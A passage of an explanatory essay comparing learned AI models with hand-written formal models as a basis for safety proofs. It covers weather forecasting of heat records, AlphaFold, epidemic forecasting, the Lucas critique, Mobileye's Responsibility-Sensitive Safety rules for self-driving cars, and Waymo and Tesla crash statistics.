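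A score that counts only record days therefore rewards forecasters who predict records too often. Zhang and colleagues knew this and added other tests, including one that counted false alarms, and HRES still did better. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, then compared several scores on the same forecasts for 2022. One of them had also led the earlier study. Their results for heat records were as follows:

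| Model | Records it missed | Forecast records that did not happen | Forecast records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally scored better than the learned models when only record days counted. With a score that also penalised false alarms, the learned models did better at longer lead times, but that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. After a statistical correction for each model's tendency to forecast too many or too few records, all the models contained roughly the same information about extremes.

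The strongest reply comes from *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), which compares two AI ensembles, a version of GenCast and the newer WeatherNext 2, with the physical IFS ensemble over land in 2022. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the IFS ensemble, and the GenCast version scored 21% better.

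Between 39 and 45% of the observed heat records were also hotter than every run of the physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. When London had its extreme heat on 19 July 2022, every IFS run from three and a half days earlier was too cool. A standard statistical correction reduced the share of records the physical ensemble missed to between 9 and 16%, but the corrected forecasts predicted records too often, and the learned systems still had better Brier scores.

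Zhang and colleagues had expected learned ensembles to have the same trouble with record-breaking weather, since they train on the same data. That expectation now looks wrong for heat. Wessel and colleagues covered only one year and did not test wind or cold, so the physical model may still have an advantage there, but it is too small to be a strong argument for hand-built models in general.

A safety proof, though, could not use either ensemble as it stands. Suppose a power company wants to prove that its transformers will not overheat. It needs an upper bound on the air temperature, but even the best learned ensemble's hottest forecast was too low for about one record in ten. The physical ensemble was worse, so being written as equations did not make it a sound overapproximation. The company could add a wide safety margin to either one, but it would have to justify the margin separately.

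### AlphaFold and the physics of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Physics-based methods calculate the forces between atoms and search for the shape with the lowest energy. This is very hard because a chain can fold in an enormous number of ways, and a small error in the calculated energies can make the wrong shape appear to have the lowest energy.

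Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that biologists had determined by experiment and from the sequences of related proteins. It reached near-experimental accuracy on a substantial fraction of proteins, according to *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*. This is a clearer precedent for the bitter lesson than weather is, because the main training data came from laboratories rather than a hand-built simulator.

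AlphaFold 3 also predicts where a small molecule, such as a drug, attaches to a protein. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 ångströms (0.2 millionths of a millimetre) of the true position 80.5% of the time on a standard test, but warns that some test cases may resemble the training data.

Researchers have tested whether such predictions follow from physics by altering the protein. *Beyond rigid docking*, a review, describes a 2024 experiment in which they changed the amino acids that hold the molecule in place so that the pocket no longer attracted the molecule, had less room for it or repelled it. AlphaFold 3 still placed the molecule in nearly the same position, and it often gave high confidence scores to physically implausible structures.

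Despite these failures, the models can still be useful to chemists. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that researchers searching for new molecules that bind to a protein found about as many good candidates with AlphaFold 2's structures as with experimental ones. The researchers could test each candidate in the laboratory and discard the bad ones.

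The failures matter more for Ammann's proposal to prove that a virus cannot enter human cells. A designer can deliberately alter the viral protein to get past the check, and if the model's predictions barely change in response, a dangerous sequence could pass. Natural proteins, which AlphaFold predicts very accurately, would be easier to check.

### Epidemic forecasts

Epidemiologists use both kinds of model. A mechanistic model describes how a disease spreads. In the simplest one,

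new infections per day = β × S × I / N,

where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I the number who are infectious, N the population, and β a rate that depends on the germ and on how much people mix. If a million people include 800,000 who can catch the disease and 1,000 who are infectious, and β is 0.25, there will be 200 new infections a day. A statistical model skips the mechanism and extrapolates from recent counts and earlier seasons.

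The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub let researchers compare learned and hand-built epidemic models. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set it up in April 2020, and each week the hub combined the latest forecasts into an ensemble. By May 2022 it had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

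No single approach won in the 2024/25 season. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) note in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* that the best individual models included simple statistical extrapolation, machine learning and a mechanistic model. The combined forecast has historically been the benchmark to beat, because models that work differently tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

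Aygün and colleagues, at Google, tried to beat the hub's ensemble with ERA, a system in which a language model rewrites forecasting programs and a tree search chooses which program to rewrite next. Each program's score measures how accurate its forecasts are and how well they reflect uncertainty, and lower scores are better. Over the 2024/25 season, ERA's forecasts of hospital admissions had an average score of 26, compared with 29 for the ensemble.

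In a separate three-week comparison, 14 of ERA's strategies beat the ensemble, and 10 of those were hybrids of two existing methods. One successful hybrid combined a mechanistic model of disease spread with a statistical model that reacts quickly to recent data. So the search kept some hand-written theory because it improved the score.

However, ERA had an unfair advantage because it made its forecasts after the season was over. Hospitals often report late, so the CDC revises its counts for weeks. The hub's teams had worked with the first, unreliable figures, while ERA had the corrected ones. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the forecasts by how much the latest count was later revised. ERA and the ensemble performed equally well when the revision was at most 1%, but ERA was 31% better when it was more than 25%. They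 concluded that the leaked corrections explained virtually the whole gain.

A fair test followed in the 2025/26 season, when a revised system submitted forecasts in real time. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that an ensemble of machine-written programs consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Bracher and Funk accept this result and add that the system led the rankings for all three diseases.

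This supports the reply that machines can write the models, even in a messier setting than a board game. The programs are ordinary code that people can read, and some contain explicit theories of how disease spreads. But their scores measure how well they forecast admissions, and a good score does not show that the underlying theory is right.

The difference appears when a health authority asks what would happen if it closed the schools. A program that only extrapolates from recent counts has no input for the closure. The mechanistic model has the transmission rate β, and if closing schools lowered β from 0.25 to 0.15, new infections would fall from 200 a day to 120. But someone has to estimate the 0.15 separately, by finding out how much less people mix when schools are shut, allowing for children who meet elsewhere.

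### Forecasting and acting

A weather forecast does not change the weather, so a forecaster only has to extend patterns in past data. A safety proof is about what happens when an AI system acts, and its actions may break those patterns. In statistical notation, the forecaster estimates P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y given that X is observed to be x, while the safety proof is about P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y if someone sets X to x.

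Suppose a human operator watched the storage tank for years and closed the inlet whenever the water passed 1.6 metres. The records would show the water peaking just above that level every time. A network trained on them would forecast that the water never gets much higher, and it would be right as long as the operator stayed. If an AI system took over the inlet, the forecast could fail on the first day, because the operator had caused the pattern.

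The formal model would survive the change, because none of its three limits depended on the operator.

Learned models can also predict the effects of actions if their training data contain enough examples of those actions. Sutton would have systems gather such data by acting. That works for a robot in a simulator and would work for a tank with a wide margin for error, but a government cannot test thousands of monetary policies because some could cause a depression.

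### The Lucas critique

Economists faced the same problem in the 1970s. Their large forecasting models contained relations fitted to past data, such as the Phillips curve, in which unemployment is lower when inflation is higher. Many thought a government could use this relation to increase employment by accepting more inflation.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that such models cannot predict the effects of a new policy. Their fitted relations reflect the decisions of people and firms, which depend partly on the policy they expect. If the policy changes, those decisions change, and so do the fitted relations.

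A simplified version of the Phillips curve shows how. Suppose that, in per cent,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Firms hire more when prices rise faster than people expected, because wages lag behind. Suppose people have expected 2% inflation for decades, unemployment has been 5% when inflation was 2%, and each extra point of inflation has lowered unemployment by half a point. An economist who fits a line to these data will predict that 6% inflation would lower unemployment to 3%. It may do so for a while, but once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment will return to 5% and inflation will still be 6%.

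The fitted line forecasts well while policy stays the same. More data from the same period would make its slope more precise but would not reveal the mistake, and neither would a larger network trained on the same data.

Economists responded with structural models, which describe people's aims, constraints and expectations. They hoped that the aims and constraints would stay fixed when policy changed. An early attempt, *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models*, modified existing models, including one from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, so that expectations responded to the policy under study.

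It is hard to judge how well structural models predict the effects of policy, because a large policy change happens once, alongside many other events, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Keynesian economists questioned whether Lucas's argument explained the 1970s, when unemployment and inflation rose together.

Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* cites work showing that the structural approach of Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent is open to Lucas's own criticism. If people are as rational as these models assume, they will also anticipate how the government chooses its policies. An analyst who treats a new policy as a complete surprise leaves out this anticipation.

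Writing down the structure therefore lets a model represent the action, but it does not make the structure true. A cautious modeller could let expected inflation range from 0 to 10% instead of predicting it. With inflation at 6%, the equation then puts unemployment between 2 and 7%. She could prove that unemployment stays at or below 7%, but that is much less useful to a government than a forecast of 3%, and the proof would still assume that the 5 and the 0.5 in the equation hold under the new policy.

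## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a hand-written model of safe driving

A driver cannot know when the car in front will brake, so Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) builds a safety proof on limits such as how hard that car can brake. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published RSS in 2017, and by 2019 RSS was running in the self-driving test fleet of Mobileye and its owner, Intel.

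### The argument against proof by mileage

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) begin *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* with the usual way to argue that a self-driving car is safe, driving it a long way and counting the crashes. They put the rate of fatal accidents for American drivers at about one per million hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a company would have to drive more than 30 million miles to show that its car is as safe as a human driver. They expect society to accept only machines that are about a thousand times safer, which raises the distance to 30 billion miles.

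Even a billion hours of driving without a death would be weak evidence. A car that causes one death per billion hours on average has a 37% chance of driving that long without causing any, so the test often cannot distinguish it from a car that never causes a death. For 95% confidence, the company would need about 90 billion miles without a death.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that changing one line of the planning software would mean starting the mileage count again. This is strict, since most changes leave most behaviour the same, but the mileage doesn't show which changes are harmless. They also reject simulated miles as a substitute. A simulator may predict the crash rate of one driving policy very well, but a new policy might occasionally make a strange move that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not include their reaction.

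### Five rules

No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. On a busy motorway, a car with others on all sides can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the car park. The safety specification is therefore narrower: the car must never cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took this standard from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others, and turned five common-sense rules into mathematics:

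1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken. A car with a green light must still brake for one that is stuck in the junction.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

### The minimum following distance

For the first rule, RSS assumes the worst plausible case. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes some time to respond and is accelerating until it does, after which it brakes at some assured minimum rate. The formula uses these quantities:

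- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is its greatest acceleration during that time.
- b_min is the braking that the rear car can be sure of.
- b_max is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

During the response time, the rear car covers v_r ρ at its original speed and another ½aρ² because it is accelerating. By then its speed is v_r + aρ. A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops, so the rear car needs a further (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min. The front car also moves forward while it brakes, by v_f²/2b_max, and the rear car can use that space. The minimum distance is therefore

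d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max,

or zero if this comes out negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s², and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The distance then depends heavily on the rear car's assured braking:

| | Assured braking 4 m/s² | Assured braking 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
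| Speed × response time | 15 m | 15 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 124 m | 62 m |
| Less front car's braking distance | 56 m | 56 m |
| Minimum following distance | about 83 m | about 21 m |

The proof is the same in both columns, but whether the rule is usable on a busy road depends on the assumptions. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum distance, a lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour with the first assumption and 4,100 with the second.

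The assumed values also determine whether the gap is safe. If the front car has unusually good brakes and slows at 10 m/s², the gap needs to be 32 metres, so a rear car following at 21 metres hits it.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that it can miss a collision that happens before they stop if the rear car has better brakes. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the formula gives a distance of zero in the example above, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's final position. But the gap shrinks by about 2.4 metres before the rear car's brakes take effect and slow it to the front car's speed. The original proof had assumed that the front car brakes harder. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for cases where the rear car does.

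### Why a proper response is enough

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the distance falls below this minimum. The proper response for the rear car is to accelerate at no more than a during its response time, then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the situation is dangerous.

The proof is by induction over time, starting from a moment when the distance between the two cars is safe. If the distance always stays safe, the cars never crash, because they would have to get too close before they could touch. If it becomes unsafe, the rear car still has just enough room at that moment to stop behind the front car, even if the front car brakes as hard as the limit allows. By responding properly, the rear car either regains a safe distance or stops without a collision. In both cases it next drives on from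 a safe distance, so the same argument applies again.

The car therefore doesn't have to predict traffic minutes ahead. It also checks each neighbouring car separately. Each check limits how much the car may accelerate, so obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all. This simple proof would fail if RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because that could conflict with braking for the car in front.

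The full model treats sideways movement similarly, and two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. If every road user follows all the rules and stays within the assumed limits, no collisions occur.

As with the cut-off rule for the hot-water tank, the proof holds no matter which policy normally sets the car's speed and lane. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) describes earlier work that used RSS as a mask on a reinforcement-learning policy to prevent collisions during training and testing.

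### Choosing the parameters

A carmaker can limit its own car's response time and acceleration by design, and can test its brakes, though ice or worn tyres may weaken braking. It can't control how hard other cars brake, so it has to assume a limit for the car in front. Without that limit, the car behind must treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still, which in the first example raises the required distance from 83 to 139 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values, with different ones for robotic and human drivers and for wet or icy roads. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open RSS software library, describes its values as suggestions open for discussion.

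*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) chose assured braking of 6 m/s² so that the safe following distance would roughly match a German rule of thumb, which is to leave a gap in metres equal to half the speed in km/h. With the paper's other values (a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 5 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s² by the car in front), the formula gives 48 metres at 100 km/h, compared with 50 under the rule of thumb. The match makes the distance familiar to drivers, but it isn't evidence that a particular car on a particular road can brake at 6 m/s².

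*RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) instead proposed an optimisation method that fits the parameters to safe and dangerous episodes without needing many crashes, and tested the result on driving recorded in Los Angeles. *SafeCast* (2025), a learned traffic forecaster, estimates braking limits and other parameters from recorded movements of road users, partly to make the rule less cautious.

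Estimating the front car's maximum braking from its past braking is risky for the same reason as estimating the storage tank's maximum inflow from its records. If a driver has never braked harder than 6 m/s², using 6 instead of 8 would cut the safe following distance from 83 metres to 64, which could be too short if the driver brakes harder in an emergency.

People also break such rules often. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that drivers in recorded German traffic broke a similar safe-distance rule about 8% of the time. In both German and Chinese recordings, about a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the car behind. Adjusting the model's parameters until normal driving satisfies its rules would build these habits into it.

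### What IEEE 2846 standardised

In April 2022 the IEEE, an engineers' association, issued IEEE 2846, a standard on these assumptions. According to its working group's page, the standard defines, for a set of driving scenarios, the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models. It is meant to be neutral between technologies, so it doesn't require RSS. A companion document from 2024 gives guidance on finding values for the assumptions.

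Mobileye's rivals took part in the group that wrote the standard. According to a status report by IEEE (2022), Jack Weast of Intel chaired the group for more than two years, and an acting chair from Waymo, a self-driving car company, succeeded him. IEEE has since approved an amendment to the standard. Agreeing on which assumptions to state helps a regulator compare two safety arguments. However, the standard doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction and, according to its own text, doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

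### Tests on recorded driving

Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tested the rule on 6,146 episodes of cars following one another on Shanghai motorways, including 223 near crashes. They built RSS into two automated speed controllers and compared them with the human drivers. RSS made at least 80% of the near crashes less severe.

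They considered the original rule too cautious, so they also tried a version that replaces the greatest possible acceleration with the car's acceleration a moment earlier and adds a small gap for when the cars are stopped. With the new version, the car drove faster on average, left smaller gaps and accelerated more comfortably. In most of the near crashes, one of the two controllers raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds. The proof can still hold, provided that the car does not accelerate harder than the new value while it is responding.

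This is good evidence for the first of the five rules. The episodes involved only cars following one another on motorways, so they do not test the rules for junctions, pedestrians or blocked views.

Other researchers have checked the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified RSS, including for cars driving towards each other, and proved that its safety conditions are optimal, meaning that any shorter distance would be unsafe under the same assumptions.

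### Errors that the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that the car knows the positions and speeds of other cars. If the cameras miss a lorry, the car may follow every rule and still drive into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and propose three sensing systems based on different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers). The car treats a situation as safe only if at least two of the three systems indicate that it is.

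Suppose each system overlooks a danger with probability at most p per hour, and raises a false alarm with probability at most p. Both kinds of error matter, because braking hard for nothing can cause a crash from behind. The probability that the combined system makes either error is then at most

6cp²,

where c measures how far the systems fail together. If they fail independently, c is 1, and p = 1 in 100,000 gives a combined error rate of 0.6 per billion hours. Engineers could test each system on something like 100,000 hours of recordings instead of a billion.

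The number of hours saved depends on c. If two systems share a weakness, and one in ten of the first system's failures coincides with a failure of the second, c is 10,000 and the bound rises to 6 per million hours. Radar can cope with bad weather that blinds a camera, so it is reasonable to expect few shared failures. But showing from data alone that two systems almost never fail together would take about as many hours as the approach was meant to save.

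*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes an extension called *perceptual uncertainty-aware RSS*, in which the car considers a set of possible scenes instead of one. The set must contain the true scene with a stated level of confidence, and the car may act only in ways that are safe in every scene in the set. Ammann defends this kind of cautious model, but the confidence level again has to come from testing the sensors.

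Road surfaces add further uncertainty. In a study funded by Intel, Koopman and colleagues, including Weast of Intel, calculated safe following distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres a second on different surfaces. The distances ranged from 1.4 metres to 727 metres, with the longest for a rear car on ice behind a car with no limit on its braking. A car that always stayed 727 metres back would be useless on a dry road.

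Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and prove a safe distance for each. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more (g is the acceleration of gravity) and the front car at no more than 1 g, about 40 metres is enough. The uncertainty is then whether the car has recognised its conditions correctly, which is still a matter of probability but is easier to test than safety on every road at once. The car can also hit ice while braking, after it has chosen its region.

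### Blame and harm

Under RSS, a car can be blameless for a death. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian on the pavement at a crossing where her light is red. The approaching car may assume that she will stay there and continue at normal speed. If she steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If she steps out too late for the car to stop and it hits her, the car is not responsible.

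Sometimes nobody is responsible for a crash under the rules. For example, a car may be following another at a safe distance when the front car swerves, revealing a stationary vehicle. The following car may be unable to stop, but it is not responsible because it was entitled to assume that the front car was keeping its own safe distance. The front car behaved badly, but it is not responsible either because it was not in the crash.

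Mobileye answers with the fifth rule, which requires a car to avoid a crash if it safely can, even when someone else is at fault, and with a proof that nobody would crash if everyone followed the rules. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to comply, but still finds the rules useful for deciding who was responsible in simulated crashes. Even with the rules, blame can be hard to assign. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that cars may disagree about when the danger began if they receive information about each other with different delays.

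This is a weakness in the specification, so a more accurate world model would not remove it. A good driver slows down when a ball rolls into the road, before any child has appeared. Koopman and colleagues suggest requiring the car to go very slowly in such cases, but somebody still has to think of each case or train a system to recognise such cases.

### Caution and traffic

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, acknowledges that the model's rules can sacrifice comfort and progress, and suggests ways to make them more permissive. The rules could distinguish cities from motorways, or take account of turn signals. They could let a car swerve as well as brake, so it could follow more closely when the next lane is free. Each change makes the model longer and adds assumptions that someone has to check.

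A simpler option for developers under commercial pressure is to keep the rule and choose less cautious parameters. The proof would still be valid, so outsiders would need to see the parameters to notice that the car had become less safe.

Mobileye's own reply is to brake earlier and more gently. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) compares this with ordinary emergency braking, which waits until a collision is a second or two away at the current speeds. If a car travels at 10 metres a second behind one travelling at 9.99, a system set to 2 seconds does nothing until they are 2 centimetres apart. Mobileye's system would start braking as soon as the distance became unsafe, but build up the force gradually. A false alarm would then be less dangerous, so engineers could make the system more sensitive and use it at high speed. It could also assist human drivers.

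Gentle braking makes the ride smoother but needs more room. At 30 metres a second, if the rear car takes 2 seconds to build up to braking at 4 m/s² and the front car can brake at 8, their formula requires a gap of about 86 metres, even with no allowance for response time. They estimate that the system would prevent roughly 99% of front-to-rear crashes. They base this figure on an assumption that sensing or hardware fails in about one dangerous situation in a hundred, not on a trial, and they say that such a failure rate would be far too high for a driverless car.

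## End-to-end driving and the safety layers that remain

RSS works with any driving policy, learned or hand-written. When Mobileye published it in 2017, engineers still wrote much of a car's policy by hand. Neural networks now do most of that work, and some developers train a single network to do all of it. Developers can keep a hand-written safety check around the learned policy, but critics of formal models expect them to drop it.

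### From modules to one network

In the older modular design, a self-driving car ran a chain of separate programs. Perception modules turned sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A prediction module estimated where each object would go, and a planner chose a path using rules and costs that engineers had written. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes one module for pedestrians, another for cars and another to tell when a light turned green. The company now calls this "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale.

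In end-to-end driving, developers train the system as a whole, from sensor input to a path or steering commands. If the path is bad, training adjusts every part of the network, including the part that interprets the images. This lets the network use information that a list of objects leaves out. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb glances at the car and shifts her weight backwards. An object list might record only "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, standing still", but an end-to-end network can learn to use the glance and the shift in weight if they help predict what she will do.

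Tesla once used explicit modules because they were easier to debug. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying the company gave them up because "codifying human values was really difficult." A programmer would have to decide, for instance, how long a car should wait behind a delivery van before crossing the centre line to pass it.

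End-to-end training makes a formal check harder to attach. The safe-distance formula needs the speeds of two cars and the gap between them, but a network that outputs only steering commands provides none of these values. To apply the formula, engineers must make the network output these values too, or run a second perception system beside it.

### What the developers run

Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the companies, which have a commercial interest in how their designs look.

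Tesla has publicly gone furthest toward end-to-end driving, scrapping its old code for a new architecture. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) says Tesla's system relies on cameras alone. The British company Wayve trains one foundation model, a large network meant to serve many purposes, for the entire driving task. According to Understanding AI, Wayve argues that such a network adapts more easily to new cities. Axios describes both companies' systems as networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. It mentions no formal model in either system and does not report whether a separate program can override the networks.

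Waymo also trains its main model end to end. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of the model exchange learned arrays of numbers, but Waymo requires the model to output objects, their attributes and a map of the road as well as a path. A separate layer in the car uses such outputs to check each path the driving model proposes. Waymo says in its 2026 post that this layer tests paths against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision.

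This sounds like RSS, but Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques from reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The check therefore seems to be partly learned. Neither post mentions a proof or a formal model. The layer may also be less independent than Waymo suggests because, according to the 2025 post, the main model outputs signals for checking paths. If that model misses a lorry, a check that relies on its list of objects will miss the lorry too.

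NVIDIA avoids part of this problem by running two systems. It describes a "safety-certified" classical stack for perception and planning, alongside an end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo, a model that takes in video and produces both written reasoning and driving actions. The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this arrangement, and NVIDIA says the classical stack provides redundancy in both sensing and planning. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lists a "policy and safety evaluator", whose name suggests that it decides when the classical stack should take over. Safety certification usually covers how carefully engineers developed the software, and does not mathematically prove that the car will be safe in traffic. NVIDIA did publish a formal model in 2019, the Safety Force Field,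 with a mathematical argument that road users who comply with it do not collide, but that does not show that the CLA's software uses it.

In Mobileye's published design, a partly learned planner proposes manoeuvres and RSS, the company's formal model, rules out the unsafe ones. RSS was running in Mobileye's test fleet in 2019, but that does not show what limits the cars the company supplies in 2026.

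Learned models have therefore replaced most hand-written driving policies, as Sutton would have predicted. Waymo explains its move to fewer, larger models in his terms, saying that data should determine what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors". Waymo, NVIDIA and Mobileye still use engineered checks, and NVIDIA and Mobileye have published formal models that support proofs.

### Waymo's crash record

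Waymo has by far the longest driverless record. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
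| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

In the most serious category, Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes, while average human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance.

The human figures come from police reports and official estimates of mileage. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, however, and none of the cities gets much snow.

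Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The reported counts were not directly comparable, because companies had to report almost any contact, even a scrape, while people report only some of their crashes. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 incidents from mid-2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60 to 75%).

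The judgement about each incident was subjective, and the mileage still came from Waymo. The human figures also covered whole urban areas, while Waymo served only parts of them. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to injure.

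Teoh and colleagues counted no deaths in Waymo crashes, but this is weak evidence of safety. At the rate in their data, human drivers would be expected to have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none.

### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarises a safety report in which Tesla counts 3.1 million miles with no employee on board, from 22 January to 18 October 2026. The company reports that its robotaxis injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes that set off airbags and 0.52 crashes with a pedestrian or cyclist.

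If those estimates suit Tesla's routes, a fleet that drove only as well as people would have had about a 2% chance of setting off no airbags. The same fleet would have had a 59% chance of hitting no pedestrians or cyclists, so Tesla's record on those crashes is nearly uninformative. The injury figure is hard to interpret because Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. It excluded a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. Waymo counts injuries to anyone in a crash that involves its car, so the two companies' figures are not comparable.

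Federal records support the milder conclusion that the crashes so far have been slow. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) found 43 reports about Tesla's robotaxis in the files of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The median speed before the crash was 1 mile an hour, and none of the crashes happened on a highway. The highest speed was 29 miles an hour, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). These reports include rides with a safety monitor on board, but Tesla's figure of 3.1 million miles excludes those rides. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles during the service's early months in Austin.

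People also help drive these cars. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026) describes five collisions that happened after a remote operator took control. It gives speeds for four of them, all under 10 miles an hour. Tesla does not disclose how often operators step in. Waymo told a US senator that its remote staff advise the car but do not drive it.

### Investigations

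The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school and caused minor injuries, according to Teoh and colleagues. NHTSA is examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis broke speed limits near schools, though none involved a crash or injury, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). A speed limit is one of the easiest rules to write as a hard check. If the reports are accurate, either no such check was in force or it did not have the right limit for those streets.

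Tesla also sells a driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Its record is separate because a person must watch the road. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in which that system or the older Autopilot was reportedly on. Redactions in the public records make it hard to tell what the software did.

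### What deserves the credit

Waymo's low crash rate is for its whole service, which combines lidar and radar, detailed maps, a learned driving model and a validation layer, and operates in a limited territory. Estimating how much the validation layer contributes would require knowing how often it overrides the driving model and how many of those overrides prevented a crash. Neither of Waymo's posts gives these figures.

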